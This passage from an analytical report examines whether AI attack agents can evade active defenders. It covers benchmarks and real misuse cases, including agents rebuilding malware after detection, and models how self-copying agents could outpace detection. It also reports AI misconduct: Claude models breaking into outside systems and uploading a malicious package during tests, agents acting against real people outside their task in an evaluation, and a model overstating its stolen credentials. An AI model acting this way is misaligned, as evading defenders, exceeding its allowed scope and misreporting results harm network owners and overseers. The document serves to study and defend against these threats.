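Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the software around them. *Incalmo* (2025) provides the clearest evidence for the role of the software. In its system, the model plans in broad terms and specialised agents carry out each task. Using Claude Sonnet 4, the system succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best competing tool succeeded in 3 with the same model. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15. Smaller models also succeeded in most of the networks, and the paper concludes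 that this division of work matters more than a model's size.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the model matters most. On Dante, a practice network with 15 machines, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags working alone, compared with 8 in the best run by the earlier Opus 4.5. Letting Opus 4.6 create a team of agents seemed to raise its score to 19, but the team had found published solutions online, and the researchers could verify only 14 flags. Eight of Opus 4.5's ten single-agent runs failed because of lost connections or stalled tools, so the gap between the models may be smaller than it looks.

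These findings are compatible because the experiments varied different things. *Incalmo* compared two very different ways of turning a model's plans into actions. On Dante, the researchers mostly varied the number of agents, which did not make each agent better at its work. ARTEMIS's success does not settle the question, since its developers left comparisons of different models and designs for later work.

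A harness can probably compensate for a weak model on tasks its designers expected. Guan and colleagues did something similar when they wrote copying tools for the Toronto worm. For adaptive evasion, it matters whether the skill comes from the harness or the model, because a harness's tools are pre-programmed. A model that can invent a tool is more likely to cope with a countermeasure the harness's designers didn't foresee.

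Zero Energy suggests that newer models have more of this ability. If AISI gave all three models the same harness, the harness can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and both Astra models always succeeded. Simple harnesses may also make the models appear less able than they are. AISI says its simple harness and its limit on how much text a model could process lowered the scores in its tests of task length.

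### A category called evasion

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, says that Astra reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Neither condition requires the model to overcome a defender who responds.

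The card's tests mostly concern finding flaws and writing exploits. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI warns that the model may have remembered some old flaws from its training data, but Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. In these exercises, the model attacks software, and no security team is present to detect the attack and stop it.

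The testing company Irregular, which evaluated Astra with OpenAI, scored evasion separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 22 short challenges in three categories. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 51% to 52% in evasion.

That is the best direct evidence that skill at breaking in can improve while skill at evasion stays the same, but it is thin. Astra always succeeded in the other two categories, so the two challenges out of 22 that it never solved must have been in evasion. A category with a few easy tasks and two that neither model can solve would produce a flat score near 50% even if the newer model were somewhat better. Irregular also doesn't describe the evasion tasks or say whether any defence was active or whether detection ended an attempt.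 The tasks might involve getting a file past a scanner, which is a much smaller achievement than surviving a security team's response.

In *Mutate to Bypass*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that an automated system could evade all seven commercial endpoint security products they tested in the laboratory.

### Antivirus software, decoys and a simulated defender

In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested against more kinds of defence. They built eight ranges with 156 machines, only 43 of which were on a planned attack route. Some ranges had antivirus software or honeypots. In some, an AI agent played the defender and reacted to signs such as repeated failed logins. Some machines restarted periodically, so the attacker had to prepare a way back in.

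OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best of the six models tested, completing 31.7% of the tasks on average, or 46.3% when the researchers told it about the weaknesses on the network. The scores combine ranges with and without defences, so they don't show how much the defences reduced success. The researchers scored an agent by the machines it had reached, and an alert alone did not end the run.

The agents' actions are more informative than their scores. When antivirus software deleted a script that gave an agent control of a server, the agent could alter the script and quickly regain control. This is adaptive evasion, but the contest was very short because nobody then updated the antivirus software to recognise the new script.

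The same agents repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the machines' logs, probably in part because they could see some defensive actions but not others. An agent can notice when a deleted script stops working, but a honeypot responds like a real service while it alerts the defender. Better reasoning may not help an agent much against defences that show no sign of having responded.

The agents also spent many steps on machines that had no exploitable weakness. This would be a bigger handicap on a well-maintained network, where most machines would have none.

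### AI defenders on the same network

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made a more direct comparison by attacking the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had one hour. Without defenders, it captured all six flags on a small network and 20 of 30 on a larger one. A single defender guarding one machine made little difference, because the attacker could usually go around that machine. When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network.

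Those zeros are weak evidence about evasion. On the small network, defenders with access to every machine finished their first round of repairs within 3 to 15 minutes, while the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag when the network was undefended. On the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The attacker had no foothold there, and a real company that defended itself this way would also cut off its own staff and customers.

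The two sides were more evenly matched on a more elaborate company network of about 20 machines. The defender began 30 minutes before the attacker, with a map of the network and the administrators' passwords. When Opus 4.6 played the defender, the attacker progressed at a third of its earlier speed and took 45% fewer machines. This is evidence that an active defence can hold an agent back without stopping it.

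A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malware that Opus 4.6 left in place. However, it did not change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Detection helped little here because the defender could not respond correctly.

In a second scenario, modelled on military intelligence work, the attacker took all 16 machines when there was no defender. It took none when a defender was present, although the network's existing protections were partly responsible. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which has an interest in promoting alias2-mini, or for the company that supplied these ranges. Their report that alias2-mini failed is therefore easier to trust than their general optimism about AI defenders.

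| Test | Result | Active defence | What detection could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs, later 6 of 10 | None | Nothing |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs | Automated endpoint protection | No security team to end the run |
| Irregular's evasion tasks | GPT-6 Astra: 52% | Not stated | Not stated |
| AgentCyberRange | GPT-5.5: 31.7% of tasks | Antivirus, honeypots or a simulated defender in some ranges | Prompt a reaction in selected ranges |
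| Dynamic Cyber Ranges, larger one-hour network | Opus 4.6: 20 of 30 flags undefended, none with every machine covered | AI defenders | Lead defenders to block the attacker |
| ARTEMIS on a university network | Outperformed nine of ten professionals | Real monitoring | Staff approved actions they would normally block |

### How small risks add up

A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. As an illustration, suppose that breaking into a machine and setting up a copy there takes seven steps, and that defenders have the same independent chance *d* of detecting each one. The chance that all seven pass unnoticed is

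(1 − *d*)^7

This comes to 48% if *d* is 10%, and 8% if *d* is 30%. Over the 32 steps of The Last Ones, a 10% risk of detection at each step would leave only a 3% chance of going unnoticed. The attacker would need to reduce the risk to about 2% per step to have an even chance.

The steps of a real attack are not independent. An agent may get through every step unseen in a part of the network that nobody monitors, and one alert on a monitored network may make defenders examine everything that follows. The formula also treats detection as the end of the attack, but an alert that nobody reads does not stop the attack.

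Agents that copy themselves, like the Toronto worm, are a second example. Their numbers grow only if the average copy makes more than one new copy before it is removed. If each copy makes a new one every four days and lasts ten days, it makes 2.5 on average, and 100 copies become nearly 10,000 after five generations. If defenders remove each copy after two days, it makes only half a copy on average, and the original 100 would produce about 100 more in total before all of them were gone.

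The two illustrations fit together. Suppose that every seven-step attempt founds a new copy unless defenders detect it, and that detection leads them to remove the copy that made the attempt. If *q* is the chance that an attempt passes unnoticed, a copy founds on average

*q* / (1 − *q*)

others before its removal. With a 10% risk at each step, this is 0.92, so the population slowly shrinks. With a 5% risk it is 2.3, and the population more than doubles each generation. If half of the undetected attempts fail for technical reasons, these figures also fall by half, to about 0.46 and 1.2.

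Adaptation could matter most near this threshold, where a modest gain in stealth can turn a shrinking outbreak into a growing one and a modest improvement in detection can do the reverse. An agent that learned which actions defenders notice might reduce its risk from 10% to 5% while remaining far from invisible. Defenders who studied the copies they removed might push the risk back up. None of the tests so far measures which side would learn faster.

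### The missing test

Such a test would have to run for weeks. Opus 4.6 had one hour on the networks where it faced defenders on every machine, the time limit for the AgentCyberRange tasks was two hours, and most Zero Energy runs finished within two days. GameOver Zeus's operators took 11 to 13 days to respond to each of the first two attacks on their botnet, so a two-day experiment would be far too short to reproduce even one of those exchanges.

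The test would also need a network with few weak machines, unlike the one the Toronto worm attacked. When targets are scarce, an agent has to search longer, and defenders can notice the search. In the illustration above, a copy with a 5% risk at each step produces an average of 2.3 others if each new copy takes seven steps to make. If searching raises that to 20 steps, the average falls to 0.56. An outbreak that grows in a neglected network could therefore die out in a well-maintained one, even if the agent is equally good at hiding in both.

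The defenders would have to learn as well. After removing a copy, they would study it, write new detection rules, apply them across the network and see whether the next copies got through. Researchers should also penalise the defenders for disrupting ordinary work, so that they can't win by disconnecting every server. An agent that is detected should lose its machine, its stolen passwords or its access to a model. Malware with a fixed plan would face equally skilled defenders, and researchers would record how many copies of each type survived every round and how quickly each type recovered.

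Computing costs need not prevent this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 for 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour. At that price, running 20 agents continuously for 30 days would cost about $157,000, and a team of skilled human defenders might well cost more.

Containing the agents is harder. In July 2026, AISI's monitoring flagged an agent sending data out of a test system through the Tor network, and staff began reviewing its activity within minutes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says agents had taken sustained action against real people, outside their assigned task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, with real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

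AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. A longer test could be just as isolated if researchers simulated the outside world, including an operator, stolen accounts and AI companies that revoke them. But the agents would be copying themselves for weeks and getting better at avoiding detection, so an accidental escape would be especially dangerous.

In April 2026, AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had no incident response. The changes Mathur reports for its next version are stronger isolation within the network and separate tests that start outside and inside it.

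## What attackers have used so far

Spies and criminals already use AI agents against networks whose owners can respond. In most of the operations that investigators have described, the agents changed course after errors or existing obstacles, and human operators dealt with any response from the defenders. The main exception is a Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malware when security products detected it.

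### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets and a handful of confirmed intrusions. The operators chose the targets and got the model to cooperate by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defences.

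The model mapped networks, found flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People decided when to go from mapping a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take in the end. According to Anthropic's shorter announcement, they made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

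The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work the model did rather than how much control it had, and it is little evidence of who would have reacted to a defender. Anthropic describes the harness adjusting its requests to what the model had discovered, but does not describe the model finding a way around a victim's attempt to block it. The model also claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. An agent with this fault could wrongly report that it had got past a defence.

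The attack's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and the company banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days. By then, the operators had apparently handed their access to some networks to other teams for longer use. The bans cut off the attackers' use of the model but did not necessarily remove them from the networks, and maintaining that access was done by people.

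### Agents that rebuilt detected malware

The Russian case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and considers it consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that others have linked to the Russian state. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. People made each targeting decision and refined the agents' instructions.

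Some of the agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When a product did, agents modified and rebuilt the malware, and they were meant to repeat this until no product detected it. The group then put the new version on disposable servers, ready for use.

This is adaptive evasion because a defender's success triggered the rewriting, and nobody had written the new version in advance. PROMPTFLUX, by contrast, was designed to rewrite itself on a timer. The agents also worked from the attackers' side, where the security products couldn't reach them.

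It is unclear how much the group gained. Anthropic describes it testing tools against security products before using them, which malware authors have long done by hand. More importantly, Anthropic also describes it replacing malware that security products had already flagged in victims' networks. Anthropic does not say how many times the group rebuilt its malware, how long each rebuild took or how long the new versions lasted. It warns that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders can deploy them. This warning concerns signatures and other static detections, so behavioural detection may still catch a rebuilt file that steals passwords in the same way.

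Fast rewriting could help attackers even if it is crude. If a security company takes a day to distribute a new signature and the agents need an hour to replace the malware, signatures will protect customers very little of the time. The group had also pre-programmed some of its malware to block security updates on the victim's computer, so new signatures never arrived.

Another group in the report, based in China, used agents to search a major security product for flaws. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the operators confirmed in their own laboratory. Such flaws might let malware disable or avoid the product instead of disguising itself again after every detection.

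Other attackers prepared for defenders' responses. A French-speaking hacktivist tampered with one victim's backups, presumably so that restoring them would bring the infection back. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters created new login details in victims' accounts so that they would still have access after passwords were changed. When these criminals stole a company's keys to an AI service, they switched to using those keys to run their attacks. An ordinary script could carry out any of these plans, although an agent may identify more quickly where one would work.

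Anthropic found that attackers still made their most important decisions themselves, including which targets to choose and how to make money. In several of the most serious compromises in its report, a person directed every step of the operation.

### Credential theft in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used agents there to steal thousands of login details in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the attacker, who was probably after money, combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt, a set of agent instructions and prepared playbooks for the scanning and theft. The agents then fixed technical problems and changed network addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the victim's own addresses, which made it look legitimate.

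When the agents fixed technical problems, they were responding to errors. They may have changed addresses in response to blocking, but the published accounts do not establish that anyone had blocked them. CyberInsider also mentions predefined instructions, so the agents may have been following a preset plan to rotate addresses, as fast-flux networks have done for years without a language model.

Google's Mandiant unit traced the operation while investigating the break-in. Six hours is a short time for defenders to notice an attack and respond, so the case offers little evidence of how the agents would have acted if defenders had tried to stop them.

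### The PaperCut campaign

On August 27, 2026, the company behind PaperCut, print management software for schools and offices, published a security advisory about flaws in the software. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian began using AI to develop attacks that exploited them. GreyNoise, a security company that studies attackers through decoy sensors, reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute.

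The attacker used OpenAI's Codex as the harness for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The software compared patched and unpatched versions of PaperCut, developed exploits and broke into a real server in just under four hours. The next day, hundreds of agents launched the main campaign and entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the end of September 2, they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems, belonging to 395 identified organisations and some that GreyNoise could not name.

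The attacker was still involved. The software asked for permission to continue about 80 minutes after the work began, and the attacker supplied a list of 28 countries to avoid. But GreyNoise counted 20 of the 440 victims in eight of those countries, and it does not know why the agents did not follow the list. Criminals often avoid countries whose police might come after them, so an agent that attacks targets there could expose its operator to arrest.

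Shortly after 17:00 UTC on September 1, the agents failed to break into a server protected by Cloudflare's web application firewall, which filters suspicious requests before they reach a site. GreyNoise does not report that they ever got past the firewall, and they had little reason to keep trying because the list included hundreds of unprotected servers. An error in the software, however, did not stop the campaign. Fourteen minutes after the failed break-in, the software found and fixed a bug of its own, and the theft of passwords continued.

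The attacker gained full control of the Windows network at only 12 organisations. At one of them, an American high school, this happened within seven minutes of the attacker getting in. GreyNoise attributes the delays between entry and full control to the attacker not following up, so the low total is not evidence of good defences.

GreyNoise had been watching the campaign's source address since early July, when the attacker was using it against other products. An operator worried about being blocked would have changed it. The campaign succeeded because it was fast and its victims had not patched their software, not because it was hard to trace or block.

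### ARTEX

ARTEX turns an objective written in plain language into commands that AI agents carry out. Its developer released it for free in July 2026 for authorised security testing. On November 13, the FBI warned that various attackers had been using it since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that in some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. The tool is especially effective against neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. Its noisy traffic may raise alerts, but defenders often have too little time to organise a response.

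People supply the objective, and the agents choose most of the steps. Help Net Security includes ARTEX among several tools that can change tactics based on the target's responses. (Another is CAIRN, an attack framework that shares its name with a defensive tool from Cisco Talos.) Those responses can include a refusal from a security product, so these agents could react to some defences. But press accounts of the FBI alert do not describe an ARTEX agent finding another way in after defenders blocked it.

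People responded to the countermeasures against ARTEX itself. The developer withdrew the program on October 8 after reports of abuse, but others kept circulating copies, modified versions and a commercial edition. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet by early November. South Korean police still managed to detain seven suspects over attacks, most of them carried out with ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

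Reports about ARTEX mix attempted attacks with successful ones. Infosecurity Magazine writes that one attack, on customers of a ConnectWise backup service, enabled access to more than 2,250 organisations' systems. NDTV Profit and iAfrica describe attempts to sign in to that many, and iAfrica adds that the security firm Huntress had identified at least 162 as compromised. If both counts are right, about 7% of the targeted organisations were confirmed compromised. Two reports on the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda also differ, though both cite CrowdStrike. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports about 140 targets breached in 11 days, while iAfrica reports more than 200 organisations attacked and at least nine compromised.

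Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents between October 3 and November 5. The most prominent campaign stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the models that searched for more keys. Symantec had captured instructions for a similar scheme but had not seen them carried out, so Amazon's account is better evidence that such a cycle can work. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon calls the operation "self-sustaining". The term describes how the attackers paid for their models, and doesn't mean that the agents could have recovered if defenders had shut down the servers they ran on.

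### An agent that kept changing targets

In another case, the recovered records contain no operator instructions after the first. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, obtained the logs of a Chinese-speaking attacker who gave tasks to an agent through Telegram. The agent used a DeepSeek model and a public harness called Hermes Agent.

In a session on May 7, 2026, the agent downloaded an exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations and identified one as vulnerable, but the attack failed because the target lacked the settings the exploit needed. The agent judged that Langflow was not worth more effort. It then compared how widely ten product families were used, looked for popular exploits and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks.

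A search returned 25,209 n8n installations in China. The agent sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit required a form anyone could use without logging in, and none of the three had one. The agent scanned more than 50 others and found no suitable form.

The agent was good at recognising when an approach had failed and choosing another, which a conventional worm can do only from a prepared list. But the obstacles were settings that the owners had chosen earlier, and nobody was reacting to the agent. It also adapted by moving on to another target, which works for an attacker who wants any vulnerable server, but malware trying to keep a particular machine has to overcome the obstacles there.

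All the autonomous attacks in the logs failed. The same person, working by hand with conventional tools, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 thinks the agent failed narrowly, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That is probably true, but the agent had thousands of installations to choose from and did not find a vulnerable one.

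Unit 42 discovered the operation because the agent exposed the keys, target lists and logs to the internet. When asked over Telegram to share files, it had started a file server in the attacker's main folder. The attacker had been careful elsewhere, emptying folders after use and limiting what the AI tools stored.

### exploit_agent and Google's November finding

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines. Its November report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, describes exploit_agent, a system Google found on an exposed server used to prepare attacks.

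When a software company announces a patch for a popular web application, exploit_agent compares the code before and after, looks for the flaw that the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. It carries out these steps "without a human in the loop". Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, lists the automated stages as finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit code and using it to gain unauthorised access.

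"Finding" here means working out a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed. The November finding also does not establish that agents chose the victims, mostly French media, entertainment and education sites, or that agents handled what came after a break-in. The server held stolen data and scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells (small programs for controlling a hacked website remotely). NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google does not give the number of victims or establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent obtained the data. A comment in the system's settings described the system as a pilot.

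A patch is a countermeasure, so exploit_agent does react to defenders. But it doesn't overcome the patch, because its exploits work only on machines that haven't installed it. Its advantage is speed, and an owner who installs the patch before the exploit is ready is safe from it.

The two Google reports cover successive quarters, so they don't establish that a sudden change happened within two months. The new conclusion also rests on evidence from one exposed server. The reports show when Google first saw such a system, which may already have been running for some time.

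Google judges that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" because they leave traces when they run without restraint, NDTV explains. Many exploits that models write also fail. After patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on October 21, hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online, according to Help Net Security. Google expects later frameworks to be stealthier and need fewer people.

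That forecast is plausible, partly because operators can reduce some of the noise by telling an agent to work slowly, and GTG-20006 already had agents working on stealth. However, Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion from one OpenAI model to the next in its tests. Mass attackers may also have little interest in stealth. Vanderlee expects the wider reach of automated campaigns to make up for any fall in their success rate, and a criminal who can enter hundreds of servers in a day can tolerate losing most of them.

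### Developers' own models

In 2026, some models attacked real systems that nobody meant them to attack. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One of the models uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that they discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. Flare's *The Age of Autonomous Attacks is Here* refers to a similar case in which OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, and expects downloadable models to match those OpenAI models within a year.

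These incidents show that a model can act against real systems without an attacker directing it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its cases, so those do not show evasion. A break-in during a test is also not evidence of lasting survival, which would require a model to keep running somewhere after its developer had tried to stop it.

### What investigators can see

| Operation | Left to people | What changed the agents' course | How investigators found it |
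|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Targets and approval of each escalation | Discoveries on the network | Activity on Anthropic's service |
| GTG-20006 | Targets and refining instructions | Detection by security products | Activity on Anthropic's service |
| Six-hour credential theft | First break-in and playbooks | Errors, possibly blocks | Mandiant's investigation |
| PaperCut | Countries to avoid and at least one permission | Errors and slow performance | GreyNoise's tracking of the attacker |
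| ARTEX | Objectives | Replies from targets | Several routes, including decoys and exposed consoles |
| Hermes Agent | First instruction | Settings on targets | The agent exposed its own files |
| exploit_agent | Setting up the system, perhaps more | New patches | Exposed server |

Investigators found most of these operations because the attackers made mistakes, made noise or used a service that its owner was monitoring. A patient agent running a downloaded model on private hardware would give investigators fewer chances to detect it. Because noisy tools are the easiest to find, Google's judgement about stealth may not hold for all attackers' tools.

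The effect can be large. Suppose 80 of 100 operations are noisy and 20 are quiet, and investigators notice 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. They would find 72 noisy operations and two quiet ones, so quiet operations would make up less than 3% of the known cases, although they were 20% of the total. The numbers are invented, but quiet operations will look rarer than they are whenever they are much less likely to be discovered.

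Each investigator also sees only part of attackers' AI use. Anthropic acknowledges that it can observe only the use of Claude, while the FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems it analysed. Google's John Hultquist told ITPro that "we can assume" all attackers now use AI in some capacity. He may be right, but his assumption includes attackers nobody has examined.

Other biases make agents look more capable than they are. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise alarming attacks. When an ordinary firewall stops an agent, the firewall's owner may see only another failed connection, so some successes of basic defences against agents go unrecorded.

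Investigators may also miss adaptation in attacks they do find. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. All fitted existing categories, but the catalogue had no entry for an agent that changes its plan during an attack. An intrusion that an agent improvised could therefore look identical in the records to one that a person planned in advance.

Companies that run decoys could collect some of the missing evidence. GreyNoise and Amazon already attract attackers' agents to systems they control. They could block an agent at a chosen moment, record what it tries next, and compare that with its behaviour after an ordinary technical failure. This would show whether these agents can tell a defender's action from a technical failure, though it would miss quieter agents that avoid decoys.
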